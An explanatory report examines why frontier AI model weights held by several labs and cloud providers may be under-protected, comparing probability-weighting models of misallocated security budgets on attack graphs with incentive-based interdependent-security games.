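# Does misjudged probability explain weak protection of frontier model weights held by several labs and cloud providers?

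## Who holds frontier model weights and why their defences depend on one another

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. An algorithm runs the model over a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough suitable computers can run the model. The developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, are often not the only companies that hold the weights. Cloud companies rent out the data centres where developers train their models and also sell access to those models, so copies may sit in several companies' systems at once, and a thief needs to steal only one of them.

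### What a thief gets, and who pays for it

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American nonprofit research organisation RAND drew on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts to argue for guarding weights in particular. Weights condense the data, algorithms and large amount of computing that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need all of those inputs to rebuild the weights, but a thief needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves, and computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

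After a breach, a developer can change passwords and close accounts, but it cannot take back stolen weights, because a thief who has moved the files to other machines no longer needs the developer. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked permanently by 2024. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer loses expensive intellectual property. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, considered it worse that the thief can remove the model's safety training and that the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what. The cloud provider also loses, though less directly. OpenAI (2026) says that Microsoft is a major shareholder and will receive a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. Directions on Microsoft (2026),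 an analyst firm, reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. A theft that wiped out OpenAI's lead would cost Microsoft and Amazon money, though presumably less than it would cost OpenAI.

Stolen weights could also be used to harm people outside the labs and cloud providers. According to HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of a blog post by Amazon's cloud arm AWS, GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" classification for cybersecurity capability. Automated safeguards watch for misuse in real time and can halt it, but they work within the hosted service and would not apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* similarly warns about what Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. The victims of an attack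 with a stolen model would probably have no contract with the companies that held the weights, and no say in how well those companies guarded the weights.

### Who holds the copies

A custodian here is any lab or cloud provider whose systems store or run a copy of the weights. OpenAI's list of possible custodians grew in 2026. On 27 April, OpenAI announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI may now serve its products through any cloud provider. AWS published *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) on 8 September; Bedrock is AWS's service for hosting other companies' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists three places where business software can access the model: OpenAI's own API (the interface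 that customers' programs use to call the model), Azure and Bedrock. Microsoft announced the same model for Foundry, its model-hosting service on Azure.

Anthropic distributes its Claude models more widely. In June, AWS (2026) offered Claude Fable 5 both on Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, and in September AWS (2026) offered Fable 5.1 in the same two ways. Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry. The evidence for Google's cloud comes only from the trade press. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models* names Google's Vertex AI as an outlet for Claude, and ChatAI's *Anthropic’s Claude Platform Is Now Fully Available on AWS* reports that Google offers its own Gemini models on Vertex AI.

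| Developer | Service it runs itself | Cloud partners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI API | Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Google Vertex AI | AWS, Microsoft; Pulse 2.0 for Google |
| Google (Gemini) | Vertex AI | Google is its own cloud provider | ChatAI |

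A cloud partner in this table does not necessarily hold a copy of the weights. There is good evidence that AWS is a custodian in its own right for the models on Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS deploys each developer's models inside its own cloud, in a dedicated account that the developer cannot access. The evidence for Foundry is less clear. Microsoft offers customers with sensitive work an option under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts after a call ends, which suggests that the calls go to Anthropic, and perhaps that Anthropic runs the model.

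The middle column also needs a caveat. A service that a developer "runs itself" may still run on rented machines, so even the developer's own copy can depend on a cloud company's locks and staff. ChatAI reports that Anthropic has secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from AWS as it expands training and deployment, and Directions on Microsoft reports that OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts' worth of Amazon's AI chips.

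### How a cloud contract divides the work

Cloud companies publish a standard division of security duties. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the provider is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software layer that divides physical machines among customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and how much that involves depends on the service. A company that rents plain servers must patch their operating systems, secure its own applications and configure the firewall. For a managed storage service, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer classifies its data, chooses encryption options and sets access permissions. Some duties apply to both, such as patching their own software and training their own employees.

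Microsoft's *Shared responsibility* describes a similar division. The customer is always responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access management. For AI services, Microsoft secures the infrastructure and model hosting.

Responsibility for the weights under this scheme depends on who is renting what. A developer that trains a model on rented servers is the customer, and the weights are its data. It has to get permissions and encryption right, while AWS has to keep intruders out of the building and the underlying systems. A bad enough mistake by either exposes the weights. Once AWS hosts the finished model on Bedrock, the customer is a business, such as a bank or software firm, that sends in prompts. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* applies the same division between security of the cloud and security in the cloud to that business. AWS is now responsible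 for the weights, and the developer, who has the most money at stake, is neither the provider nor the customer. Any promises AWS has made to OpenAI or Anthropic about guarding weights are presumably in separate agreements. The public assurances mostly concern other things. For example, AWS's claim that even its own operators cannot read data during a model run, which HKU SPACE reposted, covers customers' prompts and the model's answers.

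### RAND's attackers and security levels

The protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the class definitions, with the team sizes and budgets given below. Each safeguard below is one of many that RAND's 2024 benchmarks list for that level.

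| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | All encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
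| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

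The levels are cumulative, and the cost rises steeply. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) now offers a design for it. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

RAND defines the classes by what an operation can do, and "amateur" is only an illustration. That matters more now than it did in 2024. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI available by April 2026 made offensive cyber skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Some attackers who once belonged in OC1 have presumably moved to a higher class, so a custodian that built its defences to SL1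 or SL2 faces more people able to beat them.

### Separate copies and shared components

Security economists call security interdependent when each party's risk depends on the protection that others choose. Holders of the same weights are in that position, but their risks are linked in different ways, and the best place to spend money depends on how they are linked.

Suppose a developer and two cloud companies each hold a complete, usable copy:

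- thief → developer → weights
- thief → cloud A → weights
- thief → cloud B → weights

The thief can choose. RAND warns that weights remain open to theft, however thorough the rest of the security, if less secure copies exist elsewhere. Put invented numbers on it. Say a determined attack succeeds against the developer with probability 2%, against cloud A with 2% and against cloud B with 10%. A thief who knows this and gets one attempt goes to cloud B, so the risk to everyone is the largest of the three:

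risk = max(p₁, p₂, p₃) = 10%

If the developer halves its figure to 1%, the risk stays at 10%, but if cloud B halves its figure, the risk falls to 5%. A thief who tries all three in turn, with independent chances, succeeds with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90), or about 13.6%. Halving the developer's figure then lowers the risk to 12.7%, while halving cloud B's lowers it to 8.8%.

Now suppose that each custodian stores only an encrypted copy, and that one key system, which all of them use, releases the key:

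- thief → developer, cloud A or cloud B → key system → readable weights

Every route crosses the key system, which makes it a choke point. In graph theory this is called a minimum cut, the smallest set of steps that every route to the target must cross. If the key system fails against half of the attacks that reach it, independently of the custodians' own defences, the thief's best chance drops to 10% × 50% = 5%. Halving the key system's failure rate halves the risk again, whichever custodian the thief starts from, so spending on it protects every custodian.

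That only works if every route really does cross it. Thiergart noted in 2025 that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, and a readable copy on a laptop goes around the key system entirely. So might an attack on the weights while the model is running, which is why RAND's SL4 adds confidential computing, a way of protecting data in a processor while it is in use. A shared component can also make things worse. If one sign-in system opens every custodian's door, a thief who breaks it can skip the other defences. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* gives a mild example: customers of that platform sign in through AWS's identity system, as Bedrock customers do, so two services under different operators lean on one component. (It governs the use of the model and not, as far as anyone outside can tell, access to the weights.)

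The evidence suggests that different companies hold separate copies of the weights rather than rely on shared components. AWS keeps Bedrock's models in accounts that the models' developers cannot enter, and the developers run their own services. Shared components seem likelier within a single cloud. Already at SL2, RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights in a limited number of closely monitored systems, which is harder when a model is sold through four or five outlets.

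### Is protection too low, badly placed, or both?

The expected loss from a theft is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision brings to people who have no part in making it. Suppose cloud B could spend $5 million a year to cut the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 2%, and that a theft would cost cloud B $200 million and the developer and the public $7 billion between them. The spending would lower cloud B's own expected loss by only $2 million a year, so cloud B would lose money on it. It would also lower the expected loss of the developer and the public by $70 million a year, which is an externality of cloud B's decision.

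Free riding means enjoying protection that others pay for while contributing little. Three custodians who rely on one key system may each hope that the other two will fund it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. It can still be a bad outcome, because all three custodians can spend too little even though each is right that spending more alone would cost it more than it gained.

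Protection can be weak because of underinvestment or misallocation. Underinvestment means spending less in total than would minimise the expected losses and costs of everyone affected. Misallocation means spending a given budget in the wrong places, for example on the developer's 2% when cloud B's 10% decides the outcome. More money may fix underinvestment without fixing misallocation.

One line of behavioural economics attributes bad protection of shared systems to probability weighting, in which people act on a distorted version of the true odds, typically too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. Its central models hold the budget fixed, so they predict misallocated spending but not whether the distortion also reduces the total. Rival explanations don't involve distortion. Custodians may see the odds clearly and decline to pay for other people's safety, as cloud B does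 above, or stronger defences may be unavailable or cost more than the weights are worth.

Two features of weight custody make these explanations hard to tell apart. First, nobody knows the true odds well enough to tell easily who is misjudging them. Some experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Second, no single person sets the budget. In the behavioural models, the defender could in principle move money from the developer's defences to cloud B's, but OpenAI cannot simply reassign Amazon's security staff. Money can therefore end up in the wrong place even when everyone involved has the probabilities right.

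## The case that misjudged probability misdirects protection

A single person who controls the whole budget can also misallocate it by misjudging the odds. A group of engineers and economists, most of them at Purdue University, built the main mathematical model of how this happens. The group's regular members include Mustafa Abdallah, Shreyas Sundaram, Saurabh Bagchi, Timothy Cason and Daniel Woods. They wrote about power grids and industrial control systems rather than AI, but their model applies to any system in which an intruder must get through several defences to reach something valuable. The model assumes a fixed budget, so it covers only misallocation.

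### True odds and perceived odds

Probability weighting comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a formula for it in 1998, and Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, build it into a model of network defence:

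w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here p is the true probability and w(p) is the probability the person acts on. The natural logarithm is ln, and exp(y) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power y. Alpha (α) lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean more distortion. At α = 1 the formula reduces to w(p) = p, so the person judges the probability correctly.

| True probability | Perceived at α = 0.8 | Perceived at α = 0.5 |
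|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 11.7% |
| 2% | 5.1% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 21.9% |
| 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 43.5% |
| 90% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| 99% | 97.5% | 90.5% |

People overestimate probabilities below 1/e, or about 36.8%, and underestimate those above it, whatever the value of α. The steepness of the curve near 0% and 100% matters most for security spending. To someone with α = 0.5, a fall from 100% to 99% feels like a fall of 9.5 percentage points, while a fall from 50% to 49% feels like about half a point.

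The distortion never changes how targets rank by risk. In the earlier example, at α = 0.5, the thief's 2% chance against the developer looks like 13.8%, and the 10% chance against cloud B looks like 21.9%. Cloud B is five times as risky as the developer but seems only 1.6 times as risky. It still looks like the weakest of the three.

Prospect theory has other parts, such as the idea that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Abdallah and colleagues leave these out because an attack in their model either succeeds or fails. A stronger dislike of losses would multiply every possible loss by the same number, so it would not change where it is best to spend.

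### How a defender divides a fixed budget

The model uses an attack graph, a map of the steps that lead from an entry point to a target. Each step has a chance of success once the attacker reaches its starting point. In the simplest version, an attack on an undefended step always works, and spending x units on defending the step cuts the chance to exp(−x). One unit leaves a 37% chance, two leave 14% and three leave 5%.

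An attacker has to succeed at every step of a route, so the chances multiply. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives a route the overall chance

exp(−(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …))

Only the total spent along the route matters, not how it is divided among the steps. The attacker takes the route with the best odds, and the defender tries to make those odds as poor as possible with a budget of B units.

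An unbiased defender (α = 1) can spend the whole budget B on the choke point, or minimum cut. If the choke point contains N steps, Menger's theorem implies that the network has N routes with no step in common. Money spent on one of these routes doesn't protect the others, so however the defender divides B, at least one of them gets B/N or less. Spending B/N on each step of the choke point gives every route at least B/N, and no plan can do better. If the choke point is a single step, the whole budget protects every route.

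A biased defender, one with α below 1, distorts the chance on each step. Since −ln(exp(−x)) is just x, Prelec's formula turns exp(−x) into exp(−x^α), and the whole route appears to have the chance

exp(−(x₁^α + x₂^α + x₃^α + …))

At α = 0.5, the defender in effect adds up the square roots of the units spent on each step, so four units count as 2 on a single step but as 4 when spread evenly over four steps. The first hundredth of a unit spent on an undefended step lowers the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 99%, but the defender perceives a drop to 90.5%. *MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) attributes the misallocation to defenders greatly overestimating the benefit of investing in an undefended step.

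Abdallah and colleagues prove that misjudged probability draws money away from the choke point in a large class of networks, those with a second set of steps that every route must cross, larger than the choke point and sharing no steps with it. Suppose the defender has put the whole budget on the choke point and then moves a tiny amount ε from each of its steps to the larger set. The apparent loss of protection is roughly proportional to ε, but the apparent gain is proportional to ε^α, which is far larger when ε is small. The defender therefore always prefers to move some of the money.

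### The six-step example at α = 0.5

The paper's main example has six steps. The nodes in it are abstract, but a lab might fill them in like this:

- entry → staff network → data centre 1 → key system → weights
- entry → staff network → data centre 2 → key system → weights

Both routes use the first step (into the staff network) and the last (from the key system to the weights), so each of these is a choke point. Each of the other four steps, two through each data centre, is on only one route. An unbiased defender can put all of B on the first step, all of it on the last, or split it between them, and the attacker's chance of success is exp(−B) in every case.

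Now take a defender with α = 0.5. By symmetry, it spends the same amount s on each shared step and the same amount t on each of the four others. It wants to make the perceived chance as small as possible, which means making

2√s + 2√t

as large as possible, subject to 2s + 4t = B. At the best division, the last bit of money must seem to buy equal protection wherever it goes. An extra unit spread over the two shared steps raises the sum by 1/(2√s). An extra unit spread over the four other steps raises it by 1/(4√t), because half the money always goes to the route the attacker isn't using. Setting these equal gives √s = 2√t, so t = s/4. Putting that into the budget gives 3s = B. Each shared step gets B/3 and each of the four others gets B/12.

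Each route crosses two shared steps and two of the others, so its total is 2B/3 + 2B/12 = 5B/6. The attacker's true chance is exp(−5B/6) instead of exp(−B). (The formula that the paper prints for this cost doesn't match its own allocations. The figure here follows from the allocations.)

With a budget of six units, the options look like this:

| Division of six units | True chance of theft | Chance as the biased defender sees it |
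|---|---|---|
| 6 on one shared step | 0.25% | 8.6% |
| 3 on each shared step | 0.25% | 3.1% |
| 2 on each shared step, 0.5 on each of the others | 0.67% | 1.4% |

The second row is no better than the first, though it looks much better to the defender. The third looks even better but is 2.7 times as dangerous. The defender has spent a third of the budget inside the data centres, and half of that is wasted because the attacker goes through only one of them.

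The size of the error depends heavily on α. At α = 0.8, the same calculation makes t one thirty-second of s, and the wasted money falls to about 3% of the budget, from a sixth at α = 0.5. With six units to spend, the risk is then 19% higher than necessary, compared with 172% at α = 0.5. So in a network like this one, the damage becomes serious only if the distortion is fairly strong or the budget is large.

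The harm from bias also depends on the shape of the network. On a single route with no branches, a biased defender spreads its money evenly along the steps, which does no harm because only the total spent on the route matters. On any network, even a biased defender spends nothing on steps outside the routes it considers most dangerous.

Misjudged probability causes a different problem when attack routes differ in length. Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, consider a defender with 24 units to divide between a route of five steps and a route of two. Spending is less effective here, with x units on a step leaving the attacker a chance of exp(−x/18.2) of getting past it. An unbiased defender gives each route 12 units, and the attacker succeeds 52% of the time. A defender with α = 0.5 gives the long route only 4.8 units and the short one 19.2, because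 five small investments each look more effective than they are. The attacker then takes the long route and succeeds 77% of the time.

That case resembles separate copies of the weights more closely than the six-step example does. RAND's higher security levels require more independent layers of defence, and a biased planner might think a copy behind eight thin layers safer than a copy behind two thick ones that cost the same. But laboratory support for this prediction is poor, since more than half of Woods and colleagues' subjects gave the longer route more defence.

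### Several defenders on one network

In the full model, each defender owns some of the assets and has its own budget, which it may spend on any step, including steps inside another defender's system. Abdallah and colleagues prove that this game always has at least one Nash equilibrium, in which no defender could do better, judged by the odds it perceives, by changing only its own spending. An equilibrium exists because each defender's perceived cost is convex (bowl-shaped) in its own spending, and games with that property always have one.

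There may be more than one equilibrium. In one example, two defenders, both with α = 0.5, have budgets of 16 and 12 units and stand to lose one unit of value each. Their true expected losses are exp(−8) and exp(−12) in one equilibrium, and exp(−10) and exp(−11.28) in another. The combined loss is about six times as high in the first, although the defenders' biases and budgets are the same in both equilibria. Which one they reach depends on how they had divided their money before they began adjusting to each other. Some of the harm may therefore come from poor coordination, even among biased defenders.

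The paper defines a "price of behavioural anarchy" as the total true expected loss in the worst equilibrium, divided by the total if an unbiased planner controlled everyone's money. A value of 1 means that the worst equilibrium is as good as the planner's allocation. The paper proves that the ratio can never exceed exp(B), where B is now the combined budget. The loss is greatest if the attacker takes every asset for certain, and smallest if the whole budget protects every asset, so that each falls with probability exp(−B). The ratio of these two losses is exp(B), which is about 148 for a budget of 5 and 22,000 for a budget of 10.

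The bound is tight, meaning that some networks come as close to it as one likes. The proof uses a chain:

- entry → asset 1 → asset 2 → … → asset K

Each of K defenders owns one asset and has B/K to spend. Asset 1 is worth K, and all the other assets together are worth 1. A planner would put the whole budget on the first step, which protects everything. In the bad equilibrium, each defender guards only the step into its own asset, so asset 1 gets only B/K. With ten defenders and a combined budget of 5, the total loss is at least 82 times the loss under the planner, and this ratio approaches 148 as the chain gets longer.

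But the same equilibrium exists when nobody is biased, as stated in the proof. An unbiased owner of asset 2 gets equal protection from a unit spent on the first step or the second, since both lie on the only route to its asset, so it loses nothing by spending only on the second. The bound therefore measures the combined damage from bias and self-interest, and in the example that proves it tight, self-interest alone is enough to reach it. A large price of behavioural anarchy is therefore not evidence that anyone has misjudged a probability.

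Bias still affects the chain in a way the bound doesn't capture. Unbiased defenders also have an equilibrium in which they all put their money on the first step, which gives everyone the best possible result. Biased defenders would depart from it, because each prefers to add money to whichever step on the way to its own asset has the least. If every defender after the first is biased, the first step gets only B/K in any equilibrium. Bias can therefore rule out a good outcome that self-interest would have allowed, which seems a better argument for the behavioural account than the size of the bound.

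Bias can also help. In another example from the paper, the first defender has 5 units and the second has 20, and an attacker must go through the first defender's asset to reach the second's. Abdallah's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Behavioral Decision-Making in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Security Resource Allocation* (2022), gives the details. Each asset is worth 200, and two routes of two steps lead to the first one. If neither defender is biased, the second puts all 20 units on the last step before its own asset. The first has to cover four steps with 5 units, so each route gets 2.5 units, and the total expected loss is 200 × exp(−2.5), or 16.42.

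If the second defender has an α of 0.6, it moves 1.34 units to each of the four earlier steps and keeps 14.64 on the last. Each route to the first asset then has 5.18 units on it, and the total expected loss falls to 1.13. The second defender's own risk rises nearly fifteenfold, but it starts so small that the increase hardly matters.

The example requires a rich defender with money to spare, a poor one in front of it, and a way for the rich one to spend money in the poor one's system, which for model weights would take a contract. Still, it means that under the behavioural account, bias does not always leave a shared system worse protected. The account predicts that money will move towards less defended steps, and the effect on protection depends on who owns those steps and how much they had to spend.

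### Do people distort each step separately?

The defender in the six-step example misallocates its budget because it distorts the attacker's chance of success at each step before multiplying. If it multiplied first and distorted only the overall chance for the route, this would not happen. Prelec's function always rises with the true probability, so the route with the best true odds for the attacker would also look the most dangerous, and the budget that minimizes the true danger would also minimize the perceived danger.

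For example, putting all six units from the table on a shared step leaves a true 0.25% chance of a successful attack, while spreading them over all six steps leaves 0.67%. A defender with α = 0.5 who distorts only these final figures perceives them as 8.6% and 10.7%. Both are far too high, but the defender still correctly chooses the shared step. With one target, distorting only the probabilities of whole routes causes no misallocation, however small α is.

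If a planner protecting model weights receives one overall figure for each custodian, as in the example with 2%, 2% and 10%, bias gives the planner no reason to spend in the wrong place, because the planner still correctly identifies Cloud B as the riskiest.

Woods and colleagues give two reasons for the stepwise version. The first is that security managers use threat assessment tools that estimate how likely an attacker is to breach each component, and a person then has to interpret those estimates. If managers see these estimates one component at a time, they may well distort each one separately. The second reason comes from research on gambles with several stages, where people may "fold back", weighting the odds at each stage and working backwards from the end. Here Woods and colleagues cite *The Missing Link* (Epper and Fehr-Duda, 2018), which connects probability weighting with how people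 value the future.

Woods and colleagues also remark that the alternative "does not yield interesting comparative statics", meaning that changing α would not change the allocation. That is a fair reason for theorists to study the stepwise version, but it isn't evidence that people think that way. When Woods and colleagues measured α in the laboratory, they worried that subjects would multiply first, so they avoided round numbers and did not allow pens or calculators. A security team at a large company has spreadsheets and can multiply first.

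The answer probably depends on what the person who sets the budget reads. The model describes a security chief who reads a list of scores for separate components, and it applies much less to one who reads the result of a simulated break-in along a whole route.

The size of the error also depends on which probability is distorted. Abdallah and colleagues distort the attacker's chance of success on each step, while Woods and colleagues distort the defender's chance of stopping the attack, because the standard theories apply the weighting to the better outcome first. The results differ because Prelec's curve isn't symmetrical. In a network with two routes that share one step and have two more steps each, an unbiased defender with 24 units would put them all on the shared step. A defender with α = 0.5 puts 17.4 there in Woods and colleagues' version, but only 12 if the attacker's chance is distorted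 instead. If each unit is as effective as in Woods and colleagues' two-route example, the attacker's true chances of success are 27%, 32% and 37%, respectively. Both distortions help the attacker, but the second raises the attacker's chance by twice as much.

Some spreading of defenses is rational. The advice to concentrate on a choke point relies on the exponential formula, under which each unit cuts the attacker's remaining chance of success by the same fraction. Woods and colleagues also try a formula under which the first unit on any step adds an unusual amount of protection and later units add much less. An unbiased defender with 24 units then puts 15.6 on the shared step and 2.1 on each of the other four, while a defender with α = 0.5 puts 12.7 and 2.8. A lab's spending on many layers therefore doesn't by itself show that the lab misjudges probabilities. An outsider would also need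 to know how much protection each layer provides, and labs rarely publish that information.

One version of the behavioural account still holds if people distort only overall probabilities. In his thesis, Abdallah considers a defender with several assets of different value, each of which an attacker might take independently. The defender must weigh one loss against another as well as rank the dangers, and distortion changes that trade-off. The defender shifts money towards the most valuable assets and spends on fewer assets. In a simulation with four assets, a defender with α = 0.4 had a true expected loss about 3.5 times that of an unbiased one. *Security Investment Over Networks with Bounded Rational Agents* (2022) similarly finds that the more a planner with many targets misperceives probabilities, the fewer and more valuable the targets it protects.

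Defenders who misjudge probability spread protection too widely across the routes to one target, but concentrate it too much when they have separate targets to protect. Copies of the same weights are closer to one target, because a thief who has one copy has little use for a second. A lab dividing money between its newest model and several older ones is closer to having separate targets, so bias should lead it to neglect the older models. Anyone testing this explanation on real labs has to decide which case applies before looking at the spending, because otherwise almost any pattern could pass for bias.

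Imperfect defenders can also be modeled without assuming that they distort probabilities. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) uses quantal response, in which people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Defenders who make such mistakes can also put money in the wrong places.

### Morshed, a tool that computes the unbiased allocation

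If bias is the problem, software can calculate how to divide the security budget instead. Abdallah and colleagues designed a tool for this called Morshed. It takes an attack graph, a budget, the initial chance that each attack step succeeds and an estimate of how much spending changes that chance. It then computes how a defender who judges probabilities without distortion (α = 1) would divide the budget, and a manager can compare the result with the current plan. The designers also suggest using this comparison to train security staff and to show the operator of a large system which parts to audit.

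They tested it on simulated attack graphs for five kinds of system, one of them in two versions. The "gain" is the total loss under a biased defender's allocation divided by the total loss under Morshed's. The average gain is for a population in which half of defenders are unbiased and the rest have α between 0.4 and 1. The maximum gain is for α = 0.4.

| Simulated system | Steps | Steps in the choke point | Average gain | Maximum gain |
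|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar generator and vehicle charger | 32 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Industrial control, outside attackers | 20 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Industrial control, inside attackers | 26 | 8 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Online shop | 26 | 1 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Internet telephony | 28 | 2 | 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Power grid with 300 nodes | 822 | 98 | 5.9 | 11.3 |

These figures show how much worse a biased defender would do if the model describes the defender's thinking correctly. They don't measure whether companies that adopted the tool suffered fewer thefts. The computation isn't new either, since for a single round of attack Morshed's allocation is the same as that of a 2002 method that looks for the choke point directly. The more useful comparison may be with a rule that spreads money equally over every step an attacker could use. For the online shop, that rule left the attacker a 28% chance of success,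 against 12% under Morshed's allocation, so managers could lose a lot by following a simple rule of thumb, whether or not they misjudge probabilities.

Morshed also has a learning mode, in which a defender repeatedly divides its budget and sees how much it lost each time. In the simulations, a strongly biased defender needed about 100 rounds before it chose the unbiased allocation more than 90% of the time. A lab could practise on simulated attacks, but it can't learn this way from real thefts because it couldn't undo the first one.

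Using the tool for model weights would require inputs that may not exist. Its designers took their starting probabilities from a public database of software flaws, which wouldn't cover a bribed employee. They also treated each step as independent of earlier ones, and acknowledge that this can give inaccurate estimates. For a frontier model, someone would have to draw one graph covering several companies' systems and assign probabilities to attacks about which RAND's experts disagreed completely. Budget holders would then have to follow the result, and Woods and colleagues cite evidence that security experts ignore algorithmic advice when it is more accurate than their own judgement.

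## The case that incentives alone explain underinvestment

A custodian that judges every probability correctly can still protect the weights too little, because it pays the full cost of its defences and gets only part of the benefit. The Council of Economic Advisers made this argument about private firms in general in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warning that the externalities of cyberattacks may lead them to "rational underinvestment". Unlike the behavioural models, this account is meant to explain why the budget is too small in the first place.

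### A game between two custodians

The economists Kunreuther and Heal set out the standard model in *Interdependent Security* (2002), which the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* published in 2003. Their first example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 reached the plane in London after travelling from Malta through Frankfurt.

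Kunreuther and Heal's airline example can be adapted to two custodians of the same weights, with the numbers unchanged. An unprotected custodian has a 0.2 chance of a theft through its own systems. An unprotected partner exposes a custodian to a further 0.1 chance of loss. A theft costs each victim 1,000. Protection costs 185 and removes a custodian's direct risk, but not the risk from its partner. Both custodians know all this, care only about their expected costs and decide at the same time whether to protect the weights.

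| Expected cost to one custodian | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| It protects | 185 | 285 |
| It doesn't protect | 200 | 280 |

The 285 is the price of protection plus 0.1 × 1,000 for the risk from the partner. The 280 is 0.2 × 1,000 for the custodian's direct risk plus 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 for the risk from the partner. The 0.8 is included because the loss can happen only once, so the partner's failure adds no damage in the 20% of cases where the custodian has already lost the weights.

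Protection costs a custodian 185. If the partner also protects, protection saves the custodian 200 and is worth buying. If the partner doesn't, protection saves only 180 and isn't worth buying, because in a tenth of the cases where it would have stopped a theft, the loss comes through the partner anyway.

The game therefore has two Nash equilibria. Either both custodians protect the weights, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. When neither does, each would gain 95 if both switched but lose 5 if it switched alone. Distorted probabilities would move these thresholds, but the equilibrium in which neither protects the weights exists without any distortion.

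The problem is worse at a price of 250. Protection then costs more than the 200 it saves, even if the partner protects, so neither custodian buys it. Both would still be better off if each paid 250 than if each bore 280, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A believable promise from the partner is enough to get both to protect at 185, but at 250 each would break its promise, so someone has to enforce the agreement.

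### How well the model fits stolen weights

The assumption that the loss can happen only once fits weights fairly well. The first theft puts the model beyond the developer's control, and a second theft of the same model usually does less additional harm, though it could still do some if, for example, a criminal gang steals a model that a foreign intelligence service already has. The single-round game also omits the effects of repeated play. Developers release new models every few months, so custodians can reward or punish each other's past behaviour.

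Weights differ from airlines in how far the damage spreads. A bomb destroys one plane, so adding more airlines hardly changes the incentive to screen bags. With ten airlines and the same probabilities, an airline whose rivals are all unprotected still finds protection worth buying at any price up to 180.9. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with a computer network, where one infected machine can harm all the others. That is closer to the position of several companies holding the same weights. If none of the other n − 1 members protects itself, protection is worth

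p(1 − q)^(n−1) L

where p is the direct risk, q is the risk from each other member and L is the loss. With p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, this comes to 180 for two members, 162 for three, 131 for five and 77 for ten. As the network grows it falls towards zero.

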